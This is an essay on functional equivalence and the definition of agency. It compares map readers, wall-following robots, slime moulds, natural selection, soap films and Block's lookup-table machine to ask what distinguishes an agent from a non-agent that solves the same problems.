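# Can Non-Agents Do What Intelligent Agents Do? Functional Equivalence and the Definition of Agency

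## What would it mean to do what an agent does?

In philosophy and the study of artificial intelligence, an agent is a being or system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. People and dogs are agents, rocks and rivers are not, and opinions differ about machines. Agents solve problems, but so do many processes that hardly anyone would call agents. Two systems are functionally equivalent, roughly, when they do the same job, whatever goes on inside them. How far a non-agent can be functionally equivalent to an intelligent agent is partly a question about problem solving and partly about what "agent" should mean.

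A person with a map can get out of a hedge maze by finding her position, tracing the corridors ahead, rejecting those that end in a hedge, choosing the shortest of the rest and walking it. A wheeled toy without a map can roll forward while keeping a touch sensor on its right side against the hedge. If all the hedges are connected, the toy gets out as surely as the person does, usually by a longer route, but no part of it ever compares corridors or chooses one.

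### The usual picture of an agent

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, gives the usual picture of an agent as a loop:

1. The agent observes its surroundings.
2. From its observations it builds a model of the world.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of the actions open to it.
4. It chooses among them by its preferences over those effects. (Economists and AI researchers write such preferences as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.)
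5. It carries out the choice, then observes what came of it and goes round again.

The article's title names a powerful program that carries out some of these steps and not others. The loop therefore describes a complete agent, but a program can carry out part of it without the rest.

Step 2 gives the agent a *world model*, which is information in a system from which one could predict how the system's actions would affect its surroundings. *Search* means generating candidate solutions and testing them until one is good enough. A burglar who tries one key after another is searching without a model of the lock. *Planning* is search over possible actions that uses a world model to predict and compare their effects before acting. Steps 3 and 4 together amount to planning. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far to what it does next, however the system carries out that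 rule. The map reader and the toy both have policies, but only the map reader plans.

Philosophers of action start with the difference between raising an arm and an arm going up in a spasm. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, something is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are those that make sense of the action from the agent's own point of view, typically a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Donald Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand loosens. He had the right mental states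 and got the result he intended, but the loosening merely happened to him. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is, but causal theories of this type are possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action, according to a companion entry in the encyclopedia.

The loop and the standard theory partly overlap. Belief corresponds roughly to the model and desire to the preferences, but on the standard theory a single desire and a single belief can be enough for an action, even if the system doesn't forecast or compare rival actions. Both accounts define agency by what is inside the system. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, it is appropriate to credit a system with beliefs and desires, and so with agency, when doing so helps to predict what it will do. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists on this point and hold that the system must actually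 have the right states, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so.

### Three strengths of equivalence

Two processes are *outcome equivalent* when they bring about the same result in the cases that actually arise, as the map reader and the toy do if both get out of the maze. This is a weak relation, because the two may still produce different results in other cases. If the toy started beside a hedge that wasn't connected to any others, it would circle that hedge until its battery died, while the map reader would still walk out.

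Two systems can also produce the same outcomes for very different reasons. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, imagined a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a particular pattern of long and short pulses. Someone could easily build a second box that follows this regularity, and nobody studying the regularity could tell the two apart while the first box continued its usual work. But the first box is transmitting English words in Morse code. The single pulse is an *e*, the double pulse is an *i*, the special pattern is a *c*, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the first box switched to German, its output would no longer show the regularity, but the second box would continue to produce it.

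Pylyshyn calls a match that would survive such a switch *weak equivalence*: two systems have the same input-output behaviour on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. The processes between input and output may differ. In *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) connects weak equivalence with Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its conversation, and gives the example of PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a patient with paranoia. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of teletype interviews with PARRY and with human patients, and did no better than chance at telling which was which. Dawson treats tests of this sort as tests of weak equivalence. Strictly, the psychiatrists' results establish only outcome equivalence, because they cover only the interviews that took place, and extending them to every possible interview is an inference. Reading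 the program's code will not always justify that inference either. As the computer scientist Noson Yanofsky noted in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, no general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function, though a proof may be easy for particular pairs.

*Strong equivalence*, also Pylyshyn's term, requires in addition that the two systems reach their outputs by the same internal steps. Mergesort and quicksort, two standard ways of sorting numbers, return the same answer for any list but reach it by different steps, so they meet the weaker condition and fail this one. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Given 3, 1, 4, 2, it makes the sorted halves 1, 3 and 2, 4, and then takes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Quicksort picks one number, say the first, puts everything smaller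 before it and everything larger after it, and does the same within each part. Given the same list, it picks 3, puts 1 and 2 before it and 4 after it, and has only the pair on the left still to check.

Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, arranges such cases on three levels. Programs are at the top. Ann and Bob may each write a mergesort, and their code will differ in detail. Algorithms are in the middle, where Ann's and Bob's programs count as one and a quicksort program counts as another. Functions are at the bottom, where all three programs count as one because they all sort. Weakly equivalent systems compute the same function, while strongly equivalent systems share at least the same algorithm. Dawson's definition of strong equivalence also requires the same *architecture*, meaning the same set of basic operations from which the system builds its procedure.

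An observer who cannot open a system can still get evidence about its steps from its timing, its errors and the intermediate stages it passes through. Timing can distinguish two sorting algorithms, for example. On a list of 1,000 numbers already in order, a quicksort that always picks the first number as its pivot makes 499,500 comparisons, while mergesort makes fewer than 10,000. Dawson describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, used intermediate stages to study a person solving a puzzle in which letters stand for digits (DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D = 5). The person talked aloud for twenty minutes, and from the 2,186-word transcript Newell and Simon drew a graph of 238 states of knowledge, including dead ends. A program of 14 rules reproduced 75 to 80 percent of the graph. That is far better evidence of a shared process than a correct answer would be,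 but Newell and Simon had derived the rules from the same transcript, so the figure measures how well the program fits one person on one puzzle.

Strong equivalence has its own weakness, because "the same steps" has no fixed meaning. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise relation captures it. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6 the remainder is 3, and 3 divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 3. The version closer to what Euclid wrote subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, producing 15, 9 and 3 along the way. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and the difference disappears on a very simple machine that naturally divides by repeated subtraction.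 Blass and colleagues also build chains of small changes that turn one algorithm into a quite different one, though no single change clearly makes it a different algorithm.

This does not make mergesort and quicksort the same, but it does mean that a claim of strong equivalence, or a claim that a system lacks an agent's internal process, needs a stated level of description. "It compares options before acting" may be true of a system at one level and false at a finer one, where there are only voltages or firing neurons.

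### Two meanings of "functional"

"Functionally equivalent" can mean either weak or strong equivalence, because "function" has two senses. In mathematics and computing, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a paper on how evidence could bear on computational theories of the mind, uses this sense when it considers the idea that rival algorithms with the same inputs and outputs are "functionally or logically equivalent".

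Functionalists in the philosophy of mind mean something else. They hold that a mental state such as pain is defined by its causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. How the inner states affect one another matters, but what they are made of does not, just as a valve may be brass or plastic. Psychologists combine both uses in a single method, functional analysis. As the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* describes it, this method first specifies a system's overall mapping from input to output, then breaks that mapping down into an organised set of simpler sub-functions.

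So mergesort and quicksort are functionally equivalent in the mathematician's sense but not in the philosopher's. A functionalist can consistently accept that a device would give every answer a person would give and still deny that it has a mind. On the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, agency is also a matter of having the right functional organisation. This is function in the philosopher's sense, so behaviour alone does not settle whether something is an agent.

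### Matching an agent and defining one

Whether a non-agent can do what an agent does therefore depends on how close the match must be. The non-agent might have to match the agent's outcomes, its behaviour on all inputs or its internal process, and each of these is a separate question. If something that is plainly not an agent matches an agent at one of these levels, what they share at that level cannot be what makes the agent an agent.

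The argument works only if the definition of "agent" doesn't settle the question in advance, and quick definitions tend to do so. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, finds them either uninformative or too broad. Defining agency as the capacity to act explains hardly anything, because we still need to explain what acting is. If agency is instead the capacity to make things happen, then the sun is an agent when it burns skin, and so is vinegar when it curdles milk.

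Defining agency by what it achieves makes the question circular. LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of rationality and AI, defines agency as "effectively acting with an environment to achieve one's goals". If that is all agency is, anything that pursues goals as effectively as an agent is itself an agent, and no discovery about mazes or moulds could reveal a non-agent that does so. A defender might fairly reply that the toy in the maze has no goals of its own, but the definition then depends entirely on what counts as having a goal. Ferrero leaves open whether having a goal consists in a pattern of outward behaviour, such as persisting, getting round obstacles and stopping on arrival, or requires an inner representation of the goal.

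A non-agent can be equivalent to an agent at a given strength only if the definition of agency requires something that equivalence of that strength doesn't guarantee. If agency is a matter of how well talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour, as it is for Dennett, then two systems that behave alike on every input are either both agents or both non-agents, so there can be no weakly equivalent non-agents. If agency requires planning, or causation by beliefs and desires, such non-agents are possible in principle, and it is worth asking whether any could exist in practice. A *strongly* equivalent non-agent is possible only if agency requires something besides the right process. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues have proposed such a definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "minimal agency". It requires an organism to maintain itself through its own metabolism, so a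 robot that copied a bacterium's every control step would not be an agent, although the bacterium is.

Ferrero's advice is to start with a rough definition as a stand-in and let the investigation correct it. The five-step loop will do for that purpose, provided there are cases to correct it against. Any serious account of agency, whether it rests on deliberation, on the processing of symbols or on reasoning about what would happen otherwise, has to give a verdict on these six:

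- Natural selection has produced eyes and wings out of chance variation and unequal reproduction, with no foresight at any stage.
- A slime mould, a single-celled organism without a nervous system, can connect pieces of food by short paths.
- A lookup table is an imaginary system that stores a response for every possible history of inputs and computes nothing else.
- A person acting from habit drives the usual way home with her mind on something else.
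- A chess program that searches generates possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that comes out best.
- A thermostat measures the gap between the temperature of a room and a setting, and switches the heating on or off to close it.

Whether a system does what an agent does need not be a yes-or-no question. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. They describe systems by seven capacities, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning, each of which comes in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor.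 Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some claim to be an agent. They put a grain of sand drifting in the current in a fundamentally different class, even if it happens to move in much the same way.

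## Which processes solve problems without deciding anything?

Natural selection, slime moulds, soap films and a toy that follows one wall all reach solutions that a person would have to work out. On the usual description, none of them compares options and chooses one. They work in different ways, and we can learn more about what each has in common with an agent from how it fails than from how it succeeds.

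### Natural selection

Natural selection happens wherever organisms vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring because of how they differ. These variants become more common, new differences arise among their descendants, and the cycle repeats. If one animal in a thousand carries a variant that brings 1 percent more offspring, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and carriers make up half the population after about 700 generations. A light-sensitive patch of skin can become a pit, and then a chamber with a lens, through a long series of such replacements, provided each stage is of some use to the animals that have it.

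Nothing in natural selection represents an eye that doesn't exist yet. The rival designs are living animals, and the only test is how many offspring they leave. A change that would become valuable after ten more changes gives no advantage until then, and if the steps in between do harm, the lineage can't get past them. The human eye has a blind spot because the optic nerve leaves through the retina. An octopus eye has none because its nerve fibres run behind the retina, but no series of small improvements seems to lead from our arrangement to the octopus's.

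Chance is another limit, because useful variants often disappear early when their few carriers die by chance. The blog essay *Fruit of Preterition* gives the rule of thumb that a fitness difference *s* outweighs chance only if |*s*| × *N* is at least 1, where *N* is the effective size of the population (roughly, the number of individuals that breed). By this rule, an advantage must be at least 0.01 percent to outweigh chance in a population with 10,000 breeders, and at least 1 percent in one with 100.

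### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that can live as one large cell, with millions of nuclei and a network of tubes that carry fluid back and forth. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and two colleagues grew it in a maze. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* (Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki, 2017) describes the experiment. The researchers covered a sheet of agar jelly with plastic film, leaving only the corridors exposed, because the mould avoids the dry film. Pieces of mould placed around the maze merged into a single cell that filled every corridor, with food at the entrance and the exit. The cell then withdrew from the dead ends, and a few hours later one thick tube connected the two food sources by the shortest route.

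Two forks gave only four possible routes. *Formation and Optimisation of Vein Networks in Physarum* (Almeida, 2023) reproduces the measurements, which were 33 and 41 millimetres for the alternatives at one fork and 44 and 45 at the other, each give or take a millimetre. The second pair is too close to tell apart, so the result depends on the first.

The tubes do the work. The parts of the cell that sit on food contract rhythmically and push fluid from one site to the other. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid widen, and tubes that carry little shrink. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, reduce this to two equations. The flow *Q* through a tube of length *L* is

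*Q* = *D*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*L*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pressures at its ends and *D* is its conductivity, which rises with its thickness. The conductivity itself changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = *f*(|*Q*|) − *D*,

where *f* is a function that increases with the flow and is zero when there is none. In a dead end there is no flow, so *D* decays and the tube vanishes. Where two tubes join the same two points, the pressure difference is the same for both, and the shorter one carries more. If one tube is twice as long as the other and they start equally thick, the flow splits one third to two thirds. The shorter tube gains on the longer one and takes a still larger share.

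If *f* is |*Q*|, the shortest path always wins. If *f* is |*Q*|², an early lead in conductivity compounds, so a tube 10 percent longer than its rival wins if it starts out more than 21 percent more conductive. If *f* rises less steeply than |*Q*|, both tubes survive. No part of the cell needs information about the length of a whole route in any of these cases.

*Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (Tero, Takagi and colleagues, 2010) compared networks grown by a mould with the railways around Tokyo. The researchers laid out 36 food sources in the pattern of the region's cities and put a small mould at Tokyo itself. The railways are 1.8 times as long as the shortest network that joins all the cities, and 21 mould networks averaged 1.75 times. The average distance between cities along the network was the same for both, at 0.85 times the average in that shortest network.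 The railways were more robust. A single random break would cut off part of the rail network in 4 percent of cases and part of a mould network in about 20 percent, or 14 percent when the researchers used bright light to keep the mould off areas representing mountains and water.

On these measures the mould and the railway builders came out nearly equal, though the mould's layouts varied from run to run. This outcome equivalence is weaker evidence about planning than it may seem. Tero and colleagues point out that most transport networks grew up without any clear overall design, so the railway wasn't the work of one planner either.

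Other experiments have gone less well. Mayne (2017), in *When the path is never shortest*, laser-cut a plan of a two-bedroom flat, put oat flakes in the rooms, lit the walls to repel the mould, and ran the experiment three times for 48 hours. The mould took three different routes, and only one was as short as the best route a computer found. Another was 2,060 millimetres long, when the shortest possible was 1,795. This suggests that the mould's success depends a good deal on the set-up. It doesn't overturn Nakagaki's result, because there were only three runs and visiting several rooms in a good order is harder than joining two points.

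It also matters where the mould starts. Adamatzky (2011), in *Slime mould solves maze in one pass ... assisted by gradient of chemo-attractants*, placed it at a single point in an outer corridor, with an oat flake at the centre. Chemicals from the flake spread along the corridors, and the mould grew towards higher concentrations until it reached the flake in one pass. *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (2017) reports that the path the mould found in those runs was not the shortest one.

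Some biologists would object to the claim that the mould decides nothing. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, defines a decision as selecting one of several alternatives on the basis of features that the organism can perceive, whatever the mechanism. By that definition the mould makes decisions all the time. In one experiment it grew along two rows of feeding sites, one richer than the other. Of ten candidate rules for how it divided its effort, the one that fit best was to explore each row in proportion to the food already found there. This rule performs nearly as well as the mathematically optimal one, yet it needs no centre to compare the two rows, since each part of the cell need only respond to the food nearby. Reid's definition is reasonable for comparing moulds with ants and people, but it doesn't imply that anything in the mould represents two options and weighs them.

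### Solvers that are not alive

Physical processes can find paths without any living material. Adamatzky (2016), in *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm*, describes a maze etched in glass and filled with helium. A high voltage between the entrance and exit makes the gas glow along the shortest path within half a second. In another maze, a coloured liquid pumped in at one opening traces the path to the other in about half a minute. Adamatzky speculates that all these devices, including slime mould, carry out a procedure that the engineer C. Y. Lee described in 1961. The procedure labels every square next to the exit 1, every unlabelled square next to those 2, and so on until the maze is full. It then traces a path from the entrance by repeatedly moving to a lower number. In the devices, a gradient of voltage, pressure or scent takes the place of the numbers.

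Soap films can also find short networks. The problem is to join several points by lines of the least total length, with extra junctions allowed. It is NP-hard, which means roughly that a fast general method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems. When two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped in soapy water, a film forms between the pegs and surface tension reduces its area. For a 2005 survey of physical shortcuts to hard problems, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson used copper rods as pegs to test an old claim among computer scientists that this solves the problem at once. With only a few pegs, the film often formed the shortest network. With more pegs, it sometimes settled into a longer one and stayed there.

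For example, four pegs could stand at the corners of a rectangle 5 centimetres wide and 4 high. The film can form a horizontal bar with two arms at each end, with a total length of 5 + 4√3, or about 11.9 centimetres. It can also form a vertical bar with two arms at each end, with a total length of 4 + 5√3, or about 12.7 centimetres. Any small shift in the junctions makes either network longer, so a film that forms the vertical bar will keep it. To reach the shorter network, the film would first have to stretch, but surface tension pulls it back. A shape that is better than all nearby shapes but not the best overall is called a *local optimum*. The lineage with a blind spot in its eye is also at a local optimum.

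The rule "keep to the left wall" needs less equipment than any of these. The toy from the hedge maze can follow it with only its touch sensor, now on its left side, and no memory. In a maze without loops, the rule takes the toy along each corridor at most once in each direction, so it reaches the exit after travelling less than twice the total length of the corridors. In a maze with loops, the toy may circle for ever. Robot builders deal with this by adding a compass and a count of turns, which Adamatzky mentions as standard practice in industry.

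### Changing the maze

A small maze without loops might have ten forks on the way out, each with one dead end. If every stretch of corridor is 10 centimetres long, the direct route is 110 centimetres and the dead ends add another 100. A person with a map traces only the direct route. The toy also goes into and out of every dead end that opens on its left, so if there are four of those it travels 190 centimetres. A mould that starts by filling the maze has to cover all 210 centimetres. Reid puts its top speed at 5 centimetres an hour, so even the direct route would take it at least 22 hours.

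Natural selection needs a population. Suppose small creatures in a maze inherit fixed lists of ten left-or-right turns and follow them blindly. Only one of the 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible lists leads out. If the lists start out random, about a thousand creatures fail for each one that succeeds. Fewer fail if creatures that get further find more food and have more young, because selection can then correct the list one turn at a time.

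All four get out in the end. Now change the conditions.

| | Exit moved to a former dead end | Gap cut in a wall, making a loop | One attempt, and dead ends are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited list of turns | Fails until a mutant has the right turn | Usually fails, because later turns come at the wrong forks | 1 chance in 1,024 for a random list |
| Slime mould | Can succeed after exploring again, over hours or days | Succeeds, often by the shorter way | Loses whatever grows into the dead ends; the rest may survive |
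| Keep to the left wall | Succeeds within 420 cm | May circle for ever | Fails at the first dead end on the left |
| Person with a map | Succeeds if told of the move | Succeeds | Succeeds if the map is right |

Meyer and colleagues note that Nakagaki's experiment used a fixed maze, without changes like these, and that moving the food is awkward because the mould's body is lying on it. But Reid and Madeleine Beekman changed a maze after the mould had solved it. Their maze was much harder than Nakagaki's, with more than 32,000 routes, and at first the mould often built networks longer than necessary. After the change, it often withdrew completely and flowed back in, and it always ended with a shortest path. Reid suggests that the trail of slime it had left behind may have helped, since the mould avoids ground it has already covered. This avoidance can also be a disadvantage. In labyrinths with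 long dead ends, a mould that took a wrong turn was slow to go back over its own trail.

Getting out of one maze on one day is an outcome, whereas an ability concerns what would happen across a range of mazes, including how much time and how many failed trials it would take. Sharing an ability therefore falls between outcome equivalence and weak equivalence, because two systems can share one without behaving alike on every input. The list-following creature that gets out matches the map reader's result but has almost none of her ability. The toy has more of it and the mould has more still, though neither ever used a map. The map reader's ability is also limited, because if someone had moved a hedge overnight and blocked her route, a person who trusted the map completely would walk into it.

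### The wasp that checks her burrow

Biologists have also changed the conditions to test whether an animal understands what it is doing. The most famous case is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the version Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is a mechanical routine.

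Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that it had lost the cases in which the wasps broke their routine. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported a second colony of the same species in which the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with an American species, and their wasp broke the routine after four moves on one day and after seven on another. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book, mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

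Later and better studies are just as mixed. In work published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the routine, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The repetition may also serve a purpose. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn round so they can pull the prey in after them, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey keeps it from getting stuck in the tunnel.

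So the wasps do follow routines, but they aren't the automata of the story. Keijzer suggests that the anecdote survives partly because people automatically sort things into agents and non-agents, and the story seems to show that an apparent agent isn't one. The anecdote is a poor basis for a definition of agency. A rigid response to one artificial disturbance shows that an animal lacks one ability, and whether most wasps passed the same experiments would have depended on their colony and on how long the experimenter continued.

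### Selection and control

The maze table separates processes that need many trials from processes that can succeed in one. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, draws a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A *selection* process produces many candidates, gets feedback on each, and keeps the good ones. Bad candidates do no harm because only the final output counts. A *control* process gets one attempt, in one world, and every step affects what it can do next. Demski's standard example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers using sensors and fins and flies only once.

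Natural selection is a selection process, and it works only because some creatures can fail without ending the process. If the population is a single creature, there is nothing to select. The toy, the thermostat and a growing plant are controllers. A chess program that searches is both a controller, because it can't take back a move in the game, and a selection process, because it picks each move by search. Demski describes putting a selection process inside a controller as the best known way to make the controller powerful. The person with the map does the same. She makes her wrong turns on paper, where they do no harm, so she can survive a maze in which the first real wrong turn is fatal.

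The nesting also goes the other way. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on layered forms of optimisation, treats evolution as a slow outer process that selects through actual deaths and shapes faster inner processes such as learning. If the maze changed in every generation, no fixed list of turns would last, but creatures that learned or followed walls might survive. Selection can thus produce abilities it doesn't have, and those abilities may carry traces of the selection that produced them.

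The distinction between selection and control is blurry, as Demski admits. The mould in Nakagaki's maze seems to be an example of control because it is one organism living one life, but it also resembles selection because it first occupies every route and then discards all but one. The candidates are parts of its own body. In evolution, too, the discarded candidates are animals that lived and died, so the claim that only the final output matters fits a computer search better than it fits nature. Demski ends by wondering whether selection and control are two kinds of thing or two ways of analysing the same thing. For comparing processes with agents, it may be more useful to know whether failures happen in the world, in the system's own body, or in a model.

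Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, instead defines agency by feedback. On his account, an agent seems to be a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the device and its surroundings together move towards a target from many starting points. A car that follows a pre-programmed series of turns down a known road doesn't meet this definition, however well it drives, and neither does the creature with the inherited list. A car that shifts left whenever something comes too close on its right does. A car that simulates possible manoeuvres and picks the best has a second feedback loop inside the first. Flint warns against treating this last kind as the only sophisticated one. A tree regrows lost limbs and grows its roots towards water, apparently without any internal search, and no machine is yet as robust.

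Feedback explains why the mould copes with a changed maze and the list of turns doesn't. But it is a broad criterion, since a thermostat also has feedback, as does the current of fluid that widens a tube.

### Organisms and nature as agents

Biologists talk about agents more freely than philosophers of action do, and the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha finds four concepts in use. In the minimal sense, an agent is anything whose behaviour has its immediate cause inside it, so a dividing cell is an agent but a species going extinct is not. In AI, an intelligent agent senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response, which covers thermostats, bacteria and nearly every other organism. Economists mean something whose choices are consistent enough that it appears to maximise a single quantity. Philosophers of mind mean an agent as the standard theory defines it.

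The slime mould shows that these senses of agency differ. It counts as an agent in the minimal sense and in the sense used in AI, but for economists it is a doubtful case. Reid describes an experiment in which moulds had no preference between two options that traded food against exposure to light, but began to prefer one of them when the experimenters added a third option worse than both. A consistent chooser wouldn't do that, though people do it too. Hardly anyone would say that the mould acts on beliefs.

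Okasha also separates two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some biologists want to identify what distinguishes organisms from organs, species and ecosystems. They think organisms really are agents. AI's concept of an agent comes closest to what they mean, but it doesn't single out organisms, since cells and immune systems also respond flexibly to their surroundings. Okasha thinks the missing element is autonomy. Other biologists use agency only as an aid to thinking about adaptation. They may explain that a rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste milk on it. The explanation reflects what selection favoured, and it would be just as useful if the rat had no knowledge or desires.

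Okasha distinguishes treating the evolutionary process itself as an agent from treating the organism as one. People treat the process as an agent whenever they say that nature "chose" a design. Dennett has long defended talk of Mother Nature and her reasons, and a defender could go further and say that natural selection is literally an agent, since it has produced better engineering than any human engineer. Populations also respond to changes in their surroundings and arrive at similar eyes and wings from different starting points, so the process involves feedback. Ruling it out as an agent because it is slow or has no brain would beg the question.

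It is hard to say what natural selection aims at. In a dense wood, a tree that grows slightly taller than its neighbours gets more light and leaves more seeds, so selection favours height in every generation. Eventually all the trees are tall and have used a lot of material to grow their trunks, but none gets more light than when all were short. Each tree was "trying" to get more light, in the sense that the rat was trying to save milk. But the population as a whole didn't get more, so more light for trees cannot have been the goal of the whole process. If we define the goal as the spread of whichever variants happened to spread, the process can never fail, and calling it an agent predicts nothing that the theory of selection doesn't already predict.

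## If two systems would behave alike in every situation, can only one be an agent?

Moving the exit of the maze can show that a creature is following an inherited list of turns, but no such test could distinguish the map reader from a system that would respond in the same way to every possible change. Anyone who denied that this system was an agent would have to appeal to something other than its behaviour. Philosophers have argued about a case like this for decades, mostly about whether such a system would be intelligent.

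### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He included the word "capacity" to make the view as strong as possible, because a paralysed person and a clever person pretending to be stupid both give no sensible replies but have the capacity to give them.

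Typing speed is limited, so two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every one in which the second speaker makes sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on for the hour. In a simpler version, the programmers write a single reply for each possible history of remarks, which makes the machine a lookup table.

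The same method would work for a body. Block points out that an intelligent being could have eyes that delivered pictures made of black and white dots, like photographs in a newspaper. It could receive only finitely many sequences of such pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. The table could then control a robot that acted as intelligently as a person in every situation.

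Block's argument goes as follows:

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to behave sensibly, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A lookup table could have that capacity.
3. A lookup table is not intelligent. It has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So intelligence is not just the capacity to behave sensibly.
5. A person with the same capacity is intelligent, and what makes the difference between her and the table is how they produce their behaviour.
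6. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing behind it.

Block admits he has shown only that a table could behave sensibly, not that it could behave exactly as a particular person would. But he adds that the programmers could work out the replies from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha, which would close the gap. The time limit is also a problem, because a table written for an hour has no replies for the sixty-first minute. Block answers that people have limits too. Few could keep up a conversation for ninety years, and a table could in principle last as long as a person does. Over that period, it could be weakly equivalent to that person.

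Most people find it obvious that the table isn't intelligent, but Block also gives a reason. In Block's example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. He looks like a genius until we learn his method. So our concept of intelligence already lets us revise a judgement based on performance when we learn how the performance was produced. The example only partly supports the conclusion about the table, though, because Jones's method limits what he can do. He would lose badly if he had to play one grandmaster alone, whereas the table would behave just as an intelligent system would in every situation.

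### From intelligence to agency

Block's argument isn't about agency, and something like a sponge larva may be an agent without being intelligent. Two further premises would carry the argument across:

7. A system is an agent only if its behaviour comes from an internal process of a certain kind, such as planning, or beliefs and desires that cause actions.
8. No process of that kind goes on in a lookup table.

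It would follow that the table isn't an agent, although it behaves exactly like one. If agency requires planning, premise 8 is true by definition, because a table doesn't forecast or compare anything. If agency requires only beliefs and desires, the premise is harder to establish, because the table's current state depends on what has happened to the robot and causes what the robot does next, which is part of what beliefs do.

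Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, come close to arguing for premise 7. They think that inferring agency from outward behaviour risks mistaking mimicry for agency. In one of their examples, the best poker player at the table loses through bad luck. This shows that actual behaviour can mislead, but the better player would have won with other cards, so the difference does appear in possible behaviour. In another example, programs that maximise a reward perform as well as programs that try to reach as many different states as possible, though their internal drives differ. But the second kind's behaviour is far more varied, so the two aren't weakly equivalent. Neither example supports the claim that two systems could match in all possible behaviour and differ in agency. That claim has to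 rest on a theory of agency, such as the standard theory of action.

### How big the table would be

A small robot with three on/off sensors has 8 possible observations at each step. Over 50 steps, there are 8⁵⁰ possible histories, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. A lookup table that used one silicon atom for each history would weigh about 7 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, nearly a thousandth of the mass of the Moon, and a table for 54 steps would weigh more than the Moon.

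The toy in the hedge maze could have the same three sensors, and its policy would fit in 8 entries, because its actions depend only on what it senses at that moment. A table becomes enormous when the right response depends on the past, as it does in conversation. Block's rough estimate for an hour of talk is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. McDermott (2013) calculates more carefully in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He limits each remark to 500 characters and nearly all its words to the 10,000 most common, and still finds about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful, so even a table for the first exchange would not fit in it. Fifty exchanges would need about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries. (McDermott writes 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but his own figures multiply to the larger number.) Each entry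 would also have to specify when to reply, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

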